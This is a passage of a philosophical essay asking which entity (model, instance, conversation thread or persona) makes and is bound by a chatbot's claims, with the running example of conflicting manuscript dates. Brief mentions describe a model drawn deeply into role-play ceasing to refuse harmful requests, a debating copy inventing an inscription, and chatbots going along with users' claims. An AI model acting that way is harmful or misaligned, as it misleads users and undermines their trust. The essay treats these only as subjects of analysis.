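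This argument works well for minds but less well for commitments. Suppose a fast model tells Ana 1611, and her "How do you know?" goes to a slower one. The slower model lacks the internal state behind the claim, but it receives the claim as the assistant's own earlier words. Ana is entitled to an account of what the chatbot said, not of any unspoken plan, and the transcript contains everything it said.

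After the switch, she may be unable to find out the original reason for the date. If the fast model settled on 1611 because of some feature of the handwriting and never mentioned it, the slower model cannot report that reason. It can look for new evidence or withdraw the date. Either would meet the duty to defend or retract a claim, and people who have forgotten why they said something do the same. Beckmann and Butlin accept that different questions may call for different ways of counting AI systems, and they mention responsibility as one area where identity matters. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib have examined responsibility in the context of legal liability.

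Congdon imagines software that switches between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet at every token. He expects that the replies would still make sense, though he has not tried it. One model might write "The manuscript dates from" and the other might add "1611". If speakers are virtual instances, neither instance has made a claim. The thread view at least gives Ana one speaker for the whole sentence. But Congdon concludes that threads exist, if at all, only on the scale of single tokens, and a thread that short could not have told Ana anything either.

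He also thinks many ordinary models already come close to this, because they use a "mixture of experts", in which a router sends each token to a different subset of the weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the router affects only one part of each layer, while all tokens go through the same attention heads, so information flows from token to token as before.

Threads have their own difficulties because, as Shanahan points out, people can edit a transcript, merge it with another or continue it with a different model. Ben could type "The manuscript dates from 1640" into the place reserved for the assistant's words and ask a model to carry on. The claim would then look like one of the model's own earlier remarks. Chalmers's definition still gives the right result, because an instance succeeds another only if it receives that instance's history, and no instance ever said 1640. The claim therefore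 isn't binding, just as a forged letter doesn't bind the person whose name is on it, even if it deceives them.

Users of many chatbots can also return to an earlier point in a conversation and ask for a different reply. If Ana does this and gets 1613, her conversation has two branches, and one instance has two successors. The natural rule is that each branch is bound by what was said before the split and by its own later claims. Under this rule, the branch with the 1613 reply would not have contradicted itself, although Ana, who has seen both replies, may well feel that the chatbot has.

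### Predicting what the speaker will stand by

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman choose among the candidates using interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. As Beckmann and Butlin describe Goldstein and Lederman's criterion, the right entity is one whose behaviour follows from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, and the theorist must avoid dividing the system more finely than necessary. Goldstein and Lederman think that instances meet this criterion and models do not. They propose that an instance generally wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also wants to achieve whatever goals its prompt supplies.

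Simon, a commenter on the newsletter pauldfr, similarly suspects that much of the talk of chatbots as playing roles comes from looking for one set of beliefs and desires for a whole model. He thinks there would be less need for such talk if we attributed beliefs to agents that each correspond roughly to one conversation.

The criterion works well for Ana and Ben. Someone who has read A's transcript can predict that A will say 1611 if Ana asks again, and someone who has read B's can predict 1613. Someone who knows only the weights can predict how often each date will come up, which is a poor basis for saying what the speaker thinks. The criterion also slightly favours the conversation over the instance. A model that takes over Ana's conversation midway will probably keep saying 1611, because that date is already in the text, so attributing the same belief before and after the switch still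 predicts the answers.

But we cannot use predictions of this kind to work out who has a commitment. A man who never repays his debts is predictable, but he still owes the money. If A were likely to deny having mentioned 1611, we would have less reason to say that A believed the date, but Ana would have a stronger complaint. The criterion can help us find something stable enough to hold to its word, but whether its word binds it is a separate question.

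### Unchanged weights

The model's weights don't change when A answers Ana, so it is odd to say that they have taken on a commitment. A thing can gain a status without changing, as the number seven does when Ana makes it her lucky number. But Ana gives seven that status, whereas speakers are supposed to take on commitments by what they do.

Human cases suggest that a commitment can last even when no trace of it remains in the speaker's mind. Suppose an archivist tells Ana that a manuscript dates from 1611, and that evening a blow to the head erases the archivist's memory of the day. The archivist's beliefs about the manuscript are now the same as they were that morning. Ana may still ask for an explanation. The archivist may say "I don't remember telling you that", but it would be strange to add that the commitment had therefore lapsed.

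Brandom treats commitments as social statuses. If making a claim mainly changes how other people treat the speaker, it need not change anything inside the speaker. The objection that the model's weights stay the same is then much weaker.

It does not lose all of it, because the archivist did at least change while speaking, and can now write a note and avoid giving anyone another date. Commitments are useful partly because they guide what a speaker says next, and a claim that leaves the weights unchanged cannot guide them. In a keynote lecture, Schlangen (2025) adds that nothing counts as a commitment unless breaking it can have consequences. A defender of the model view can meet both requirements only by pointing outside the weights, to a record that instances can read and to people who act on it. The weights could then have the commitment in name, but something outside them would be keeping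 it.

### Every voice in the same weights

The same weights produce every character a chatbot plays. Suppose Ben asks a chatbot to play a seventeenth-century forger, and the forger swears that he wrote the manuscript himself in 1605. If the model is the speaker in every conversation, it seems to be committed to the forger's oath and to the opinions of every other character users have asked it to play.

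This inference is hasty, because pretence does not commit human speakers either. An actor who says on stage that he has poisoned the king need not defend the claim afterwards. The model view can include the same exception, so that the model is committed only to what it says outside a role.

It is hard to find anything that the model says outside a role. Shanahan suggests thinking of a language model as an improvising actor with a range of possible characters in play at any moment. On this picture, the helpful assistant is merely the default character. If pretence cancels commitment and the assistant is also a pretence, then the view that the speaker is the model goes from implying too many commitments to implying none, because the model never speaks out of character.

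The assistant can also be treated as a persona, Beckmann and Butlin's term for a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. They report that Christina Lu and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 kinds of character and averaged each model's internal activity for each one. These averages varied mostly along a few dimensions, and in Google's Gemma 2 27B, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation. In all three models, the largest dimension ran from roles such as teacher and librarian to ghosts and demons, and the trained assistant was close to the librarian end.

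Other work that Beckmann and Butlin cite suggests that a model can play a part without ceasing to be the assistant. A model playing Voldemort in ordinary role-play still refuses harmful requests, but one that users have drawn deeply into the character does not. Convincing portrayals of historical figures leave the model's internal marking of claims as true or false largely intact. If these findings hold up, the forger in Ben's conversation is a role the assistant is playing, and his oath commits nobody. The date 1613 does count as the assistant's claim, because B gave it as the assistant.

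Beckmann and Butlin use this evidence to propose two more candidates. On the instance-persona view, a speaker is the part of one conversation in which a single persona is active, so a conversation that drifts from the assistant to Aura contains two minds, one after the other. On the model-persona view, a speaker is the machinery in a model that produces one persona, wherever it runs. In their example of this view, a user who loses an account and then coaxes the same model back into being Aura might naturally say that Aura had returned.

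On the instance-persona view, if Ana's assistant gave her the date 1611 and then turned into Aura, Aura would be a new speaker and could disown the date. This is awkward, because a commitment should survive a change of character. Beckmann and Butlin mention Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod passed through his brain. If Gage had owed money before the accident, he would still have owed it afterwards. Both the virtual instance view and the thread view allow a commitment to survive such a change.

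The model-persona view is the most promising form of the model view. A and B both speak as the assistant, so they count as one speaker, and the forger does not count. But the view depends on personas having real boundaries, and Beckmann and Butlin admit that the mapping of the space of personas rests on one study of fairly small models. The view also unites instances that share no memories. To make that seem possible, they turn to the television series *Pantheon*, in which captors run many copies of an engineer called Chanda at once and wipe their memories every night. Each copy has Chanda's skills, temperament and values, so it is easy to call all of them Chanda, but it is harder to hold that a copy that has just woken up must defend something another copy said.

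### What B can truthfully deny

Ana now sits down at Ben's computer and types into his conversation, "You told me 1611 yesterday." B replies, "I never said 1611." Whether B's reply is true depends on what "I" refers to.

Shanahan lists several things that a chatbot's "I" might refer to. It could be the underlying model, or the running process that produced the text, which may serve many users at once. It could be all the instances running at the time, or only the one serving this user. It could also be the model together with the suspended state of one conversation. He does not think we have to choose between these. If a chatbot says "I am still learning, and our interaction will help me to improve", its "I" must refer to something beyond the current conversation, because any improvement will come later, through training. But if a user says the chatbot claimed in another window to feel happiness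 as people do, Shanahan thinks it may reasonably deny having said so, and its "I" then refers to one conversation.

On this reading, B tells the truth. If B's "I" refers to the model, its reply is false, since the model spoke to Ana through A. B would not be lying, though, because it learned nothing about Ana's conversation from Ben's. B would do better to say "I haven't said that in this conversation". That is true on every reading except perhaps the hardware view, where it is unclear which conversations count as the machine's.

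Shanahan's flexible "I" is harmless in ordinary talk but causes trouble when someone demands an explanation. A chatbot could use the wide sense to tell Ana "I have helped thousands of historians" and the narrow sense to disown an error when she complains about a date. Sports fans sometimes make the same switch, saying "we won" one Saturday and "they lost" the next. A commitment must belong to the same speaker when it is made and when it is challenged, so a listener may insist that a speaker who claims the model's record also accept its mistakes.

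The wide sense would be fair for Samantha, the artificial character in the film *Her*, because she knows about all her conversations. She tells the hero that she is holding 8,316 others and is in love with 641 other people. Shanahan observes that she is aware of them all, whereas today's instances cannot reach one another's conversations. Samantha therefore could not honestly deny what she had said in any of them. Chalmers prefers a comparison with the series *Severance*, in which office workers undergo an operation that gives them one set of memories at work and another at home. He leans towards the view that memory, more than the body, makes someone the same person over time. But if a worker misleads a colleague in the office, the colleague may still hold the person who walks out of the building accountable, even though that person, who has the same face and name, cannot explain the remark.

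Two cases show how the candidates differ. When Ana speaks to B, the weights stay the same but the thread changes. When the company's software moves Ana's own conversation to a second model, the weights change but the thread stays the same.

| The speaker is | B's "I never said 1611" is | Same weights, different thread | Different weights, same thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model | false | commitment kept | commitment lost |
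| the hardware instance | true unless the same machine served A | usually lost | lost |
| the virtual instance | true | lost | lost |
| the thread | true | lost | kept |
| the persona in one model | false if A and B both speak as the assistant | kept under the same condition | lost |
| the persona in one conversation | true | lost | lost |

Birch's position has no row, because on his account nothing lasts long enough either to keep the commitment or to lose it.

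The model view gives its worst result, and the one Ana would least expect, when the model is switched during her conversation. The second model could then truthfully write "I never said 1611" directly below the line in which the chatbot said it. The virtual instance view has the same result. Only the thread view makes the denial false, which seems a strong point in its favour for commitments, since the claim, the challenge and the denial are all in the same conversation. Its familiar drawback is that Ana can no longer hold the chatbot to the claim once she opens a new window.

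No candidate keeps the commitment in both cases. Combining them, so that a claim binds whatever shares a thread or a set of weights with its maker, would spread claims too widely. The 1611 date would bind B through the weights. If the software moved Ana's conversation to a second model, the date would also bind every instance of that model, including those that serve people who have never used the first. Each further switch would spread the claim to another set of weights, until whatever one of the company's models said bound all of them. A firm may reasonably answer for its staff in this way, but it does so because they work for the firm, whether or not they have anything else in common.

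## When parallel instances of one model contradict each other

If the speaker is the model, then the same speaker told Ana that the manuscript dates from 1611 and told Ben that it dates from 1613. A single contradiction like this would matter little, since people also contradict themselves and usually drop one of the claims when somebody points it out. How serious a problem this is for the model view depends on how often it happens and how its defenders can respond.

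### Why the same weights give different dates

Parallel instances contradict each other partly because the software picks each token by a random draw. Operators adjust this draw with a setting called temperature. A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens more of a chance, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable one. Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different answers to the same question.

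*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 blog post from Thinking Machines Lab, traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 becomes 1250. Because each step of a long addition is rounded, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the tiny difference can change which one the model picks.

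The lab sent an open model, Qwen3-235B, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, but if two dates were almost equally likely, the same variation could change which one the model gives. A and B are also not perfectly isolated from each other. If Ana's message makes a batch larger, it can change B's answer, even though none of its text reaches B.

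When the lab rewrote the software so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts came out identical. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), operators can get repeatable answers even at temperatures above 0 by fixing each request's seed, the number that starts the random draws, with an average slowdown of about 34%. So a company could arrange for Ana and Ben to get the same date, provided they typed the same words in the same context. This would hide the problem without solving it, because if everyone gets 1611 with seed 7 and 1613 with seed 8, nothing in the weights makes either date the model's real answer.

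Ana and Ben will rarely type the same words. Ana may have shown A a photograph of the last page, while Ben only described the binding. A product may also add notes about the user or pages from a web search. These differences change the probabilities of the possible replies, and controlling seeds and rounding won't undo that. Some of the resulting disagreement is reasonable, since two archivists who have seen different documents can both reason well and reach different dates.

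### How often separate sessions disagree

In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety to GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for people using ChatGPT without an account. They asked each question three times on the website and three times through the API, the interface for programmers, with and without web search. The three answers were not all the same for 6.4% to 21.2% of the questions, depending on the condition. Pairs of answers from the same condition differed 4.3% to 14.3% of the time, which implies that nearly all the splits were two against one. Website answers differed from API answers more often, 10.3% to 16.3% of the time. Because the model was the same throughout, the extra disagreement probably comes from what the website and the API each add around the user's question.

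Those questions had fixed options, so two different choices conflict. Open questions are harder to judge. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, sent 200 prompts that call for a list to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each for Germany and for the United States. They collected 60,000 answers within four days in July 2026. Two answers from the same service to the same prompt put different items first 32% of the time. But a service that recommends one board game to Ana and another to Ben has not contradicted itself. The researchers also could not tell how much of the variation came from the models and how much from web search or other parts of the services.

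*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct contradiction between two runs of the same model. The researchers put 270 real users' questions about computer security to each of five models ten times, then used software to judge whether the key sentences in one answer supported or contradicted those in another. The models answered between 89.6% and 97.4% of the questions consistently. These figures rest on an average over 45 pairs of answers per question, so a question can count as consistent despite an isolated contradiction. When asked whether HTTPS, the encrypted connection used by most websites, makes a site safe, one run of Claude Opus 4.7 said that it guarantees both encryption and the identity of the domain, while another said that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality.

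Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes an experiment, run in 2024 and repeated in 2025, in which researchers asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of more than 700 hypotheses from scientific papers was true or false. ChatGPT was consistent on only 73% of them. The models are now old. Still, the inconsistent answers can't be differences of emphasis, because the question had only two possible answers, and asking ten times is more likely to produce an unusual answer than asking three times.

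### How a single store fills with contradictions

Suppose that N people ask about the manuscript in separate sessions, and that each session independently says 1611 with probability q and 1613 otherwise. A single commitment store for the weights stays consistent only if everyone hears 1611, which has probability q^N, or everyone hears 1613, which has probability (1 − q)^N. The probability that the store ends up with both dates is therefore

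P = 1 − q^N − (1 − q)^N.

| Sessions | q = 0.6 | q = 0.99 | q = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 100 | almost 1 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | almost 1 | 0.99996 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | almost 1 | almost 1 | 0.63 |

The figure 0.63 appears twice because the chance of a contradiction is about 63% whenever the number of sessions equals 1/(1 − q). A model that gives the unusual answer once in a million times will probably have contradicted itself after a million sessions. ChatGPT has over 900 million weekly users, according to an OpenAI figure that Encarnación and colleagues cite, so better training can delay a contradiction on a popular question but is unlikely to prevent it.

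The risk of contradiction also adds up across rarely asked questions. If a model answers 1,000 questions ten times each, with q = 0.9999 for every question, the chance that its store contains at least one contradiction is again about 63%.

The assumption that every session has the same q is unrealistic, because people word their questions differently. But if q varies around the same average, the chance that all sessions agree falls, because a product of numbers with a given average is largest when the numbers are equal. Dropping the assumption therefore weakens the case for the single store. The assumption that sessions are independent matters more. A company that saved its first answer to each question and reused it would have far fewer contradictions, but it would be adding a record that the weights don't contain.

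### Keeping both dates

A defender of the model view could accept that the weights are committed to both dates and entitled to neither. Brandom's account allows this. He calls two claims incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, and people can have incompatible commitments without noticing. A historian who dates a letter to 1611 in one chapter and to 1613 in a later footnote has committed herself to both dates. Until she chooses, her readers shouldn't rely on either.

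But the historian has made one slip, while a model that answers many people will contradict itself regularly. If q is 0.99 and a thousand people ask, about 990 hear 1611 and about ten hear 1613, and on this response the model loses its entitlement to what it told the 990 because of what it told the ten. It would also lose its entitlement to say that Paris is the capital of France if one session in a thousand answered Lyon. A busy model would soon be no more entitled to its well-founded claims than to its guesses. It would be especially strange for A to lose its entitlement if it read the date off an inscription in Ana's photograph, because its grounds are no weaker when B, which never saw the photograph, tells Ben something else.

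Perhaps the weights lose entitlement only once somebody compares the two claims. Brandom thinks people may often treat a speaker as entitled until a challenge gives them reason not to. Ana could then rely on 1611 until she met Ben. This is roughly how reputations work, and it makes the response much easier to accept. But whether Ana may rely on her date would then depend on whom she happens to meet.

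Contradictions also cause a problem because speakers are usually committed to what follows logically from their claims, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Weights committed to both dates would therefore be committed to every claim. The same problem arises for people, and the usual remedy is to limit which claims a person may combine as premises. For a chatbot, the natural limit is to combine only claims from the same conversation. That would work, but commitments would then have consequences only within a conversation, which is most of what a defender of the thread view wants.

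### Whether a model ought to be coherent

Embarrassment over contradictory views, whether a historian's or a model's, assumes that there is something wrong with holding them. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether this assumption applies to language models. Nobody would call a toaster irrational for lacking coherent beliefs, because standards of rationality don't apply to toasters. They argue that the same is true of a model trained only to predict text. Its task is to match its training data, which are full of contradictions, so reproducing those contradictions is part of the task.

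Fine-tuning for truthfulness changes this, in their view. If developers reward a model for true answers, its internal states acquire the function of being true, and contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. So the norm of coherence would apply to the chatbot that Ana and Ben use.

They extend the point to degrees of belief, or credences. To find a model's credence in a statement p, they imagine asking "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, which they call as(p), and all the ways of disagreeing, ds(p). Other replies, such as declining to answer, drop out:

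cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Credences in p and in not-p ought to add up to 1 because, as Hofweber and colleagues argue following the philosopher James Joyce, credences that don't are needlessly inaccurate. Suppose a model has credence 0.7 that the manuscript dates from 1611 and also 0.7 that it does not. One can score inaccuracy by squaring the distance of each credence from the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one) and adding the results. Whichever statement is true, the model's score is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.5 and so be more accurate.

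But A and B did not violate this norm by giving different dates. Suppose the weights encode a credence of 0.6 in 1611 and 0.4 in 1613, and sessions give each date at those rates. The credences are coherent, yet two sessions will contradict each other 48% of the time. A librarian with the same credences might roll a die to decide which date to give each visitor. Her beliefs would be coherent, but she would be a poor source, because she should have said "probably 1611". Each session has the same fault independently of the other, so A would have overstated its case to Ana even if Ben had never asked.

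The norm also governs the beliefs of one thinker at one time, so two people who disagree do not violate it. Hofweber and colleagues can treat the model as one thinker because they question the weights without any surrounding conversation. Ana's photograph would change the probabilities, and it isn't obvious that the credences in her conversation should agree with those in Ben's. So even if the norm applies to the model, it does not follow that A's and B's statements belong to one speaker.

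### Letting the later date replace the earlier

Another response is that the newest claim cancels the one before, as often happens within a conversation. If A writes "1611" and then, after a second look, "sorry, 1613", Ana knows that only the second date stands.

The order of claims made in separate conversations is hard to establish. Instance B may have started its reply before instance A and finished after it. A server's clock could show which claim came last, but treating that claim as a correction would be arbitrary, because B didn't write "1613" in response to "1611". A correction replaces an earlier claim because the speaker is aware of the earlier claim and takes it back.

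The model would also switch between the dates often. With q = 0.99 and a thousand sessions one after another, it should switch about 20 times, since each of the ten or so odd answers usually causes a switch to 1613 and another back. Ana's date would stop binding the weights when somebody in another country heard 1613, and start binding them again a moment later. She could not tell which date was binding without a record of everyone's conversations, and neither could C when she asked it.

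Hofweber and colleagues doubt that norms for revising beliefs over time apply to present language models, partly because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. Developers can edit or retrain a model so that it gives up a false belief, but Hofweber and colleagues regard this as something others do to the model, with no reasoning on its part. Retraining does put versions in order, so if October's version of a chatbot gives a different date from September's, users can reasonably treat the newer version as superseding the older. That order doesn't settle a contradiction between A and B, because they run on the same weights.

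### Counting only what the weights say reliably

Most of the problems so far come from rare answers. A defender could therefore say that the weights are committed only to answers they produce reliably, and treat the ten sessions that gave 1613 as noise.

One possible test comes from *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), in which a researcher asks a model the same multiple-choice question ten times and counts the model as sure if at least nine answers are identical. With q = 0.99, a model would pass on 1611 more than 99% of the time. With q = 0.6 it would almost always fail, and by this test the weights would have no commitment about the manuscript. At values in between, the result depends heavily on chance, since a model with q = 0.9 passes about three times in four. When two answers are almost equally common, many more runs are needed to tell which is more common. Busch-Geertsema and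 colleagues found that when a service's two most frequent first items were within ten percentage points of each other, even 25 runs identified the leading one only about three times in five.

A model can be reliable without being right, as the multiple-choice study points out. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs of AI agents, which take several steps to answer a question. On the hard questions, models behaved consistently in 61 cases, and 52 of those were marked wrong, though about 30% of the 52 were correct answers in different words. The questions were classed as hard because the models mostly failed them, so a high error rate is no surprise. These errors aren't an objection to the response, because one can be committed to a falsehood, and an error that appears in every session is the kind that is fairest to blame on the weights.

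The main objection is that the response changes what a commitment is. If the weights are committed to 1611 because the model would give that answer 99 times out of 100, they were committed to it before anyone asked. A's reply is then only evidence of the commitment, as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. But the fact that Ana would have said she had locked the door, if asked, does not mean she gave her word that she had. The response describes something closer to a belief, which Hamblin distinguished from a commitment. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest a similar division. They tend to think that questions about representing the world primarily concern the language model, and that questions about dispositions to act concern the chatbot, which a company builds by sampling from the model.

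The response also does nothing to help Ben, who heard the rare answer and most needs someone to take responsibility for it. A shop's guarantee would be of little use if it covered only the goods that usually work.

It is also unclear what input "reliably" should be judged against. A answered a question that came with a photograph. With the photograph, the weights might produce 1611 in 99 sessions out of 100, and without it in only 60. If the test uses the bare question, A's well-founded claim is not a commitment of the weights. If it uses everything Ana sent, the commitment belongs to the weights in that context, and the weights running in one conversation's context are the instance.

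### A separate account for each hearer

On the last response, the model is still one speaker, but it has separate commitments to each person it talks to. It owes Ana a defence of 1611 and Ben a defence of 1613, much as a person can owe different things to two creditors.

This makes the numbers much smaller. A list kept for Ana alone includes only the sessions in which she asked. If she asks three times with q = 0.99, the chance that she hears both dates is about 3%, and if she does, she can notice the contradiction and complain. The response also helps her more than the instance view does, because she can still hold C to 1611 after opening a new window.

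The weakness of this response is that people other than the hearer may also complain about a false claim. If a politician tells one town that the treasury is full and another that it is empty, people who live in neither may call her dishonest or confused. So although the response sensibly divides the duty to give reasons between Ana and Ben, it does not address accountability.

Suppose Ana and Ben, who were given different dates, together ask a new instance which is right. The weights are then committed to defending one date to Ana and the other to Ben in the same conversation, which is impossible. They would have to withdraw one claim in front of the person who received it, as a single speaker would. Unless someone has recorded which date each person was given, the new instance has only their word that either date was given at all. A person who used the chatbot without logging in may leave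 no record that could identify them later as the same hearer.

### Two copies in a debate

Sometimes people produce the contradiction on purpose. Some AI safety researchers have proposed having two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, in the hope that each will expose the flaws in the other's case. Suppose Ana does this for her manuscript, assigning instance D to defend 1611 and instance E to defend 1613. The two then disagree because of their instructions, not by chance.

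If a claim by either instance bound both, E's first sentence would contradict a commitment E already had, and E would have to defend 1611 or withdraw it before going on. But Ana can follow debates between copies, and she would think it absurd to ask E for evidence for 1611. Each side must give reasons for its own claims, and Ana keeps a separate store of commitments for each.

D and E need not be two speakers. One person can argue both sides of a case, as law students do when they practise, and a single instance could write both halves of Ana's debate in one conversation. Ana would still keep two stores, so each store belongs to a role in the dialogue, and one bearer can play two roles. The debate refutes the claim that the weights have only one store, but a defender of the model view could give them a store for each role.

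Everyone at the debate knows that the sides were assigned, so if the manuscript turns out to date from 1640, D deserves no more blame than Marsili's debater did for defending Swift's proposal. That excuse doesn't cover A and B, who weren't assigned sides in their original conversations with Ana and Ben. They gave their dates as plain answers, and Ana and Ben were entitled to take them that way.

Even in a debate, some statements are not part of the role. Suppose E invents an inscription to support 1613, and D exposes the invention. Ana can fairly blame E for the lie and ask it to explain, but not D, which caught it. She would still be wise to check the next inscription mentioned by D or any other instance of the model, because they run on the same weights as E and could also invent one.

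### Drafts that nobody sees

A chatbot's software can also have the model write several answers to the same message in parallel and show the user only one. Suppose three instances draft replies to Ana, two with the date 1611 and one with 1613. The software shows her a reply with the majority date, 1611, and she never learns that the third draft existed.

It would be odd to say that the third draft commits anything to 1613, because an assertion needs a hearer and nobody received that draft. Authors likewise don't have to answer for sentences they cross out. So an instance can generate text in the form of a claim without making a commitment. The third instance had the same weights and conversation as the other two, and the only difference is that the software didn't deliver what it wrote.

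When three instances each prepare an answer and separate software picks the one that a user, Ana, sees, the result is awkward for the instance view, though not fatal. It implies that there were three speakers, only one of whom spoke, and that the other two stopped existing without ever being responsible for anything. The thread view handles the case more easily, because the conversation contains only what Ana was shown, and the next reply continues from there. A defender of the model view can compare the weights to an author who crosses sentences out, but an author decides which sentence to send, and here the software decides.

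That software can also change how likely contradictions are. With q = 0.99, the majority of three independent drafts gives 1611 with probability of about 0.9997. Over a thousand sessions, the chance that users receive both dates drops from 0.99996 with one draft to about 0.26 with three. The weights are the same in both cases, so whether users receive contradictory dates depends heavily on how many drafts the company generates for each answer.

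The discarded draft can still matter to Ana, because a two-to-one split is a sign that the date is doubtful, and answering only "1611" hides that doubt. She might reasonably complain if she found out, as she would if an archivist had consulted three colleagues and not mentioned that one disagreed. Agreement among drafts, however, is less reassuring than it seems. In Kim and colleagues' study of security advice, Llama 4 gave the most consistent answers of the five models but had the lowest average quality, 6.71 out of 10.

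Some chatbots occasionally show the user two drafts side by side and ask which is better. If one draft gives a date as 1611 and the other as 1613, it would be a mistake for a user named Ana to treat both as claims, since the request for a preference shows that the chatbot has not yet settled on an answer. Once she picks the first draft and the conversation continues from it, she can ask the chatbot to defend 1611, a claim she helped to select.

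## What shared weights supply without shared memory

When Ana opens a new conversation on Tuesday, instance C has no record of what A told her on Monday. Concluding from this that A's claim cannot bind C would confuse two ways that memory could matter to a commitment.

Memory might help settle who the speaker is. John Locke argued in 1694 that someone is the same person as whoever did the past actions they can remember doing. If speakers worked like that, C would be a different party from A. More practically, memory lets speakers know what they have claimed, so that they can give their reasons, avoid contradicting themselves and take back mistakes.

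Being bound by a claim is different from remembering it. The archivist who forgot a whole day after a blow to the head is still bound by the claim, because the archivist's body, name and continuous life settle who made it. A colleague who overheard the conversation with Ana might remember the claim perfectly and be able to repeat the reasons for it, but would not have to answer for it.

A person is still bound by a claim they have forgotten, and can remember a claim that someone else made, so C's lack of memory does not settle whether A's claim binds it. If shared weights make A and C the same party, as having the same body makes the archivist the same person before and after the accident, then C is like the archivist who has forgotten, and Ana only has to remind it of the claim.

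### What C has in common with A

The best argument that shared weights settle the question is that they contain so much. Everything A knew about old handwriting, inks and dating formulas before it saw Ana's photograph came from the weights, and C has all of it. Two archivists who trained at the same school have much less in common. If Ana gives C the photograph and asks why the manuscript dates from 1611, C may well point to the same inscription and reason from it the same way. Any evidence she has that A was a good judge of manuscripts is equally good evidence that C is.

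The argument becomes stronger when we consider Ana going back to A itself. If a new server takes over, it rebuilds A's internal state by the pre-filling that Beckmann and Butlin describe. If Ana could load Monday's whole transcript into a new conversation, with every word in its original place, the new instance's computation would be the same as the returning A's, apart from rounding. It would be pedantic to hold the returning A responsible for the date but not the copy.

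However, this shows only that the weights and the transcript together give Ana the same speaker again, and C has only the weights. Suppose Ana types, "You told me yesterday that this manuscript dates from 1611. Why?" and does not attach the photograph. C might reply that the handwriting suits the early seventeenth century. That is a good reason, and Ana may not mind that A had a different one. But C would have given the same answer if Ana had misremembered and a rival company's chatbot had told her 1611, because C would have received the same words. A palaeographer on another continent could probably defend the date better than C can, but has no duty to do so. Being able to give reasons for a claim is therefore poor evidence of having made it.

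C can take up the claim. If it replies, "Yes, 1611 is right, and here is why", it has asserted the date itself and must answer for it from then on, like a doctor who reads a predecessor's notes and confirms the diagnosis. Chatbots tend to go along with what users tell them, so C will usually adopt the date within a sentence or two. I suspect this is why C so often seems to have inherited A's claim. If C instead looks at the photograph and answers "I would say 1613", it is like a new doctor who disagrees with the old one.

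### If A had said something else

One way to test whether A's claim constrains C is to ask what would have been different if A had made another claim. What an instance is disposed to say next depends on its weights and the text it has received. A's text on Monday evening includes its own answer, so if A had said 1613, that text would have been different, and so would A's later replies. C's text on Tuesday morning contains nothing about the manuscript. If A had said 1613, C would still have had the same weights and text, so it would have been disposed to say the same things.

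A and C may still agree because they share the same weights. Suppose an outsider knows that the weights produce one of the two dates 90% of the time, but doesn't know which one. Before hearing from A, the outsider should think it 50% likely that C will say 1611. After A says 1611, the probability rises to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). But if the outsider already knew that the weights favoured 1611, the probability would be 90% whatever A had said. A's answer is evidence about the weights, which influence both answers, but it has no effect on C's answer.

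*Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Bart Geurts's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with a pair of cases. In the first, Betty emails Fred to say that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Fred and Barney now have the same information, but neither knows that the other has it. In the second, she writes to both in one message, and her visit becomes common ground between them, something each can take for granted in dealing with the other. Training resembles the separate emails because it gives every instance the same information, but no information about what other instances have told users. Geurts also points out that two people can share a belief without sharing a commitment, and most people believe many things they have never asserted to anyone.

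But the forgetful archivist fails the same test. If the archivist had said 1613 before the accident, the blow would have erased the memory of that too, and the archivist would be no different that evening. Since the archivist still has to answer for the claim, failing the test is not enough to free C. It shows that the weights do not serve as memory in practice, but not that A and C are different parties.

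The archivist who wakes up in the evening is a later stage of the person who spoke to Ana that morning. C is not a later stage of A, because both started from the trained model, which had not told Ana anything.

| Later speaker | Continues from whoever made the claim? | Knows of the claim without help? |
|---|---|---|
| The archivist the next day | yes | yes |
| The archivist after the accident | yes | no |
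| The colleague who overheard | no | yes |
| Instance C | no | no |

The weights A used to answer Ana on Monday still exist on Tuesday, but A's answer is not part of them. A defender of the model view will say that the same thing spoke to Ana on both days because the weights last. But someone who reads in a library on Tuesday is not responsible for what another reader concluded from the same books on Monday.

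### Whether the commitment would help Ana

Harris (2019), in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, summarizes Geurts's theory of commitment before criticizing it. A commitment relates two people and a proposition. A speaker who is committed to a hearer to the truth of a proposition must act consistently with it. The hearer may then act on it too, and may hold the speaker responsible if it turns out to be false. On this theory, people make commitments to coordinate what they do.

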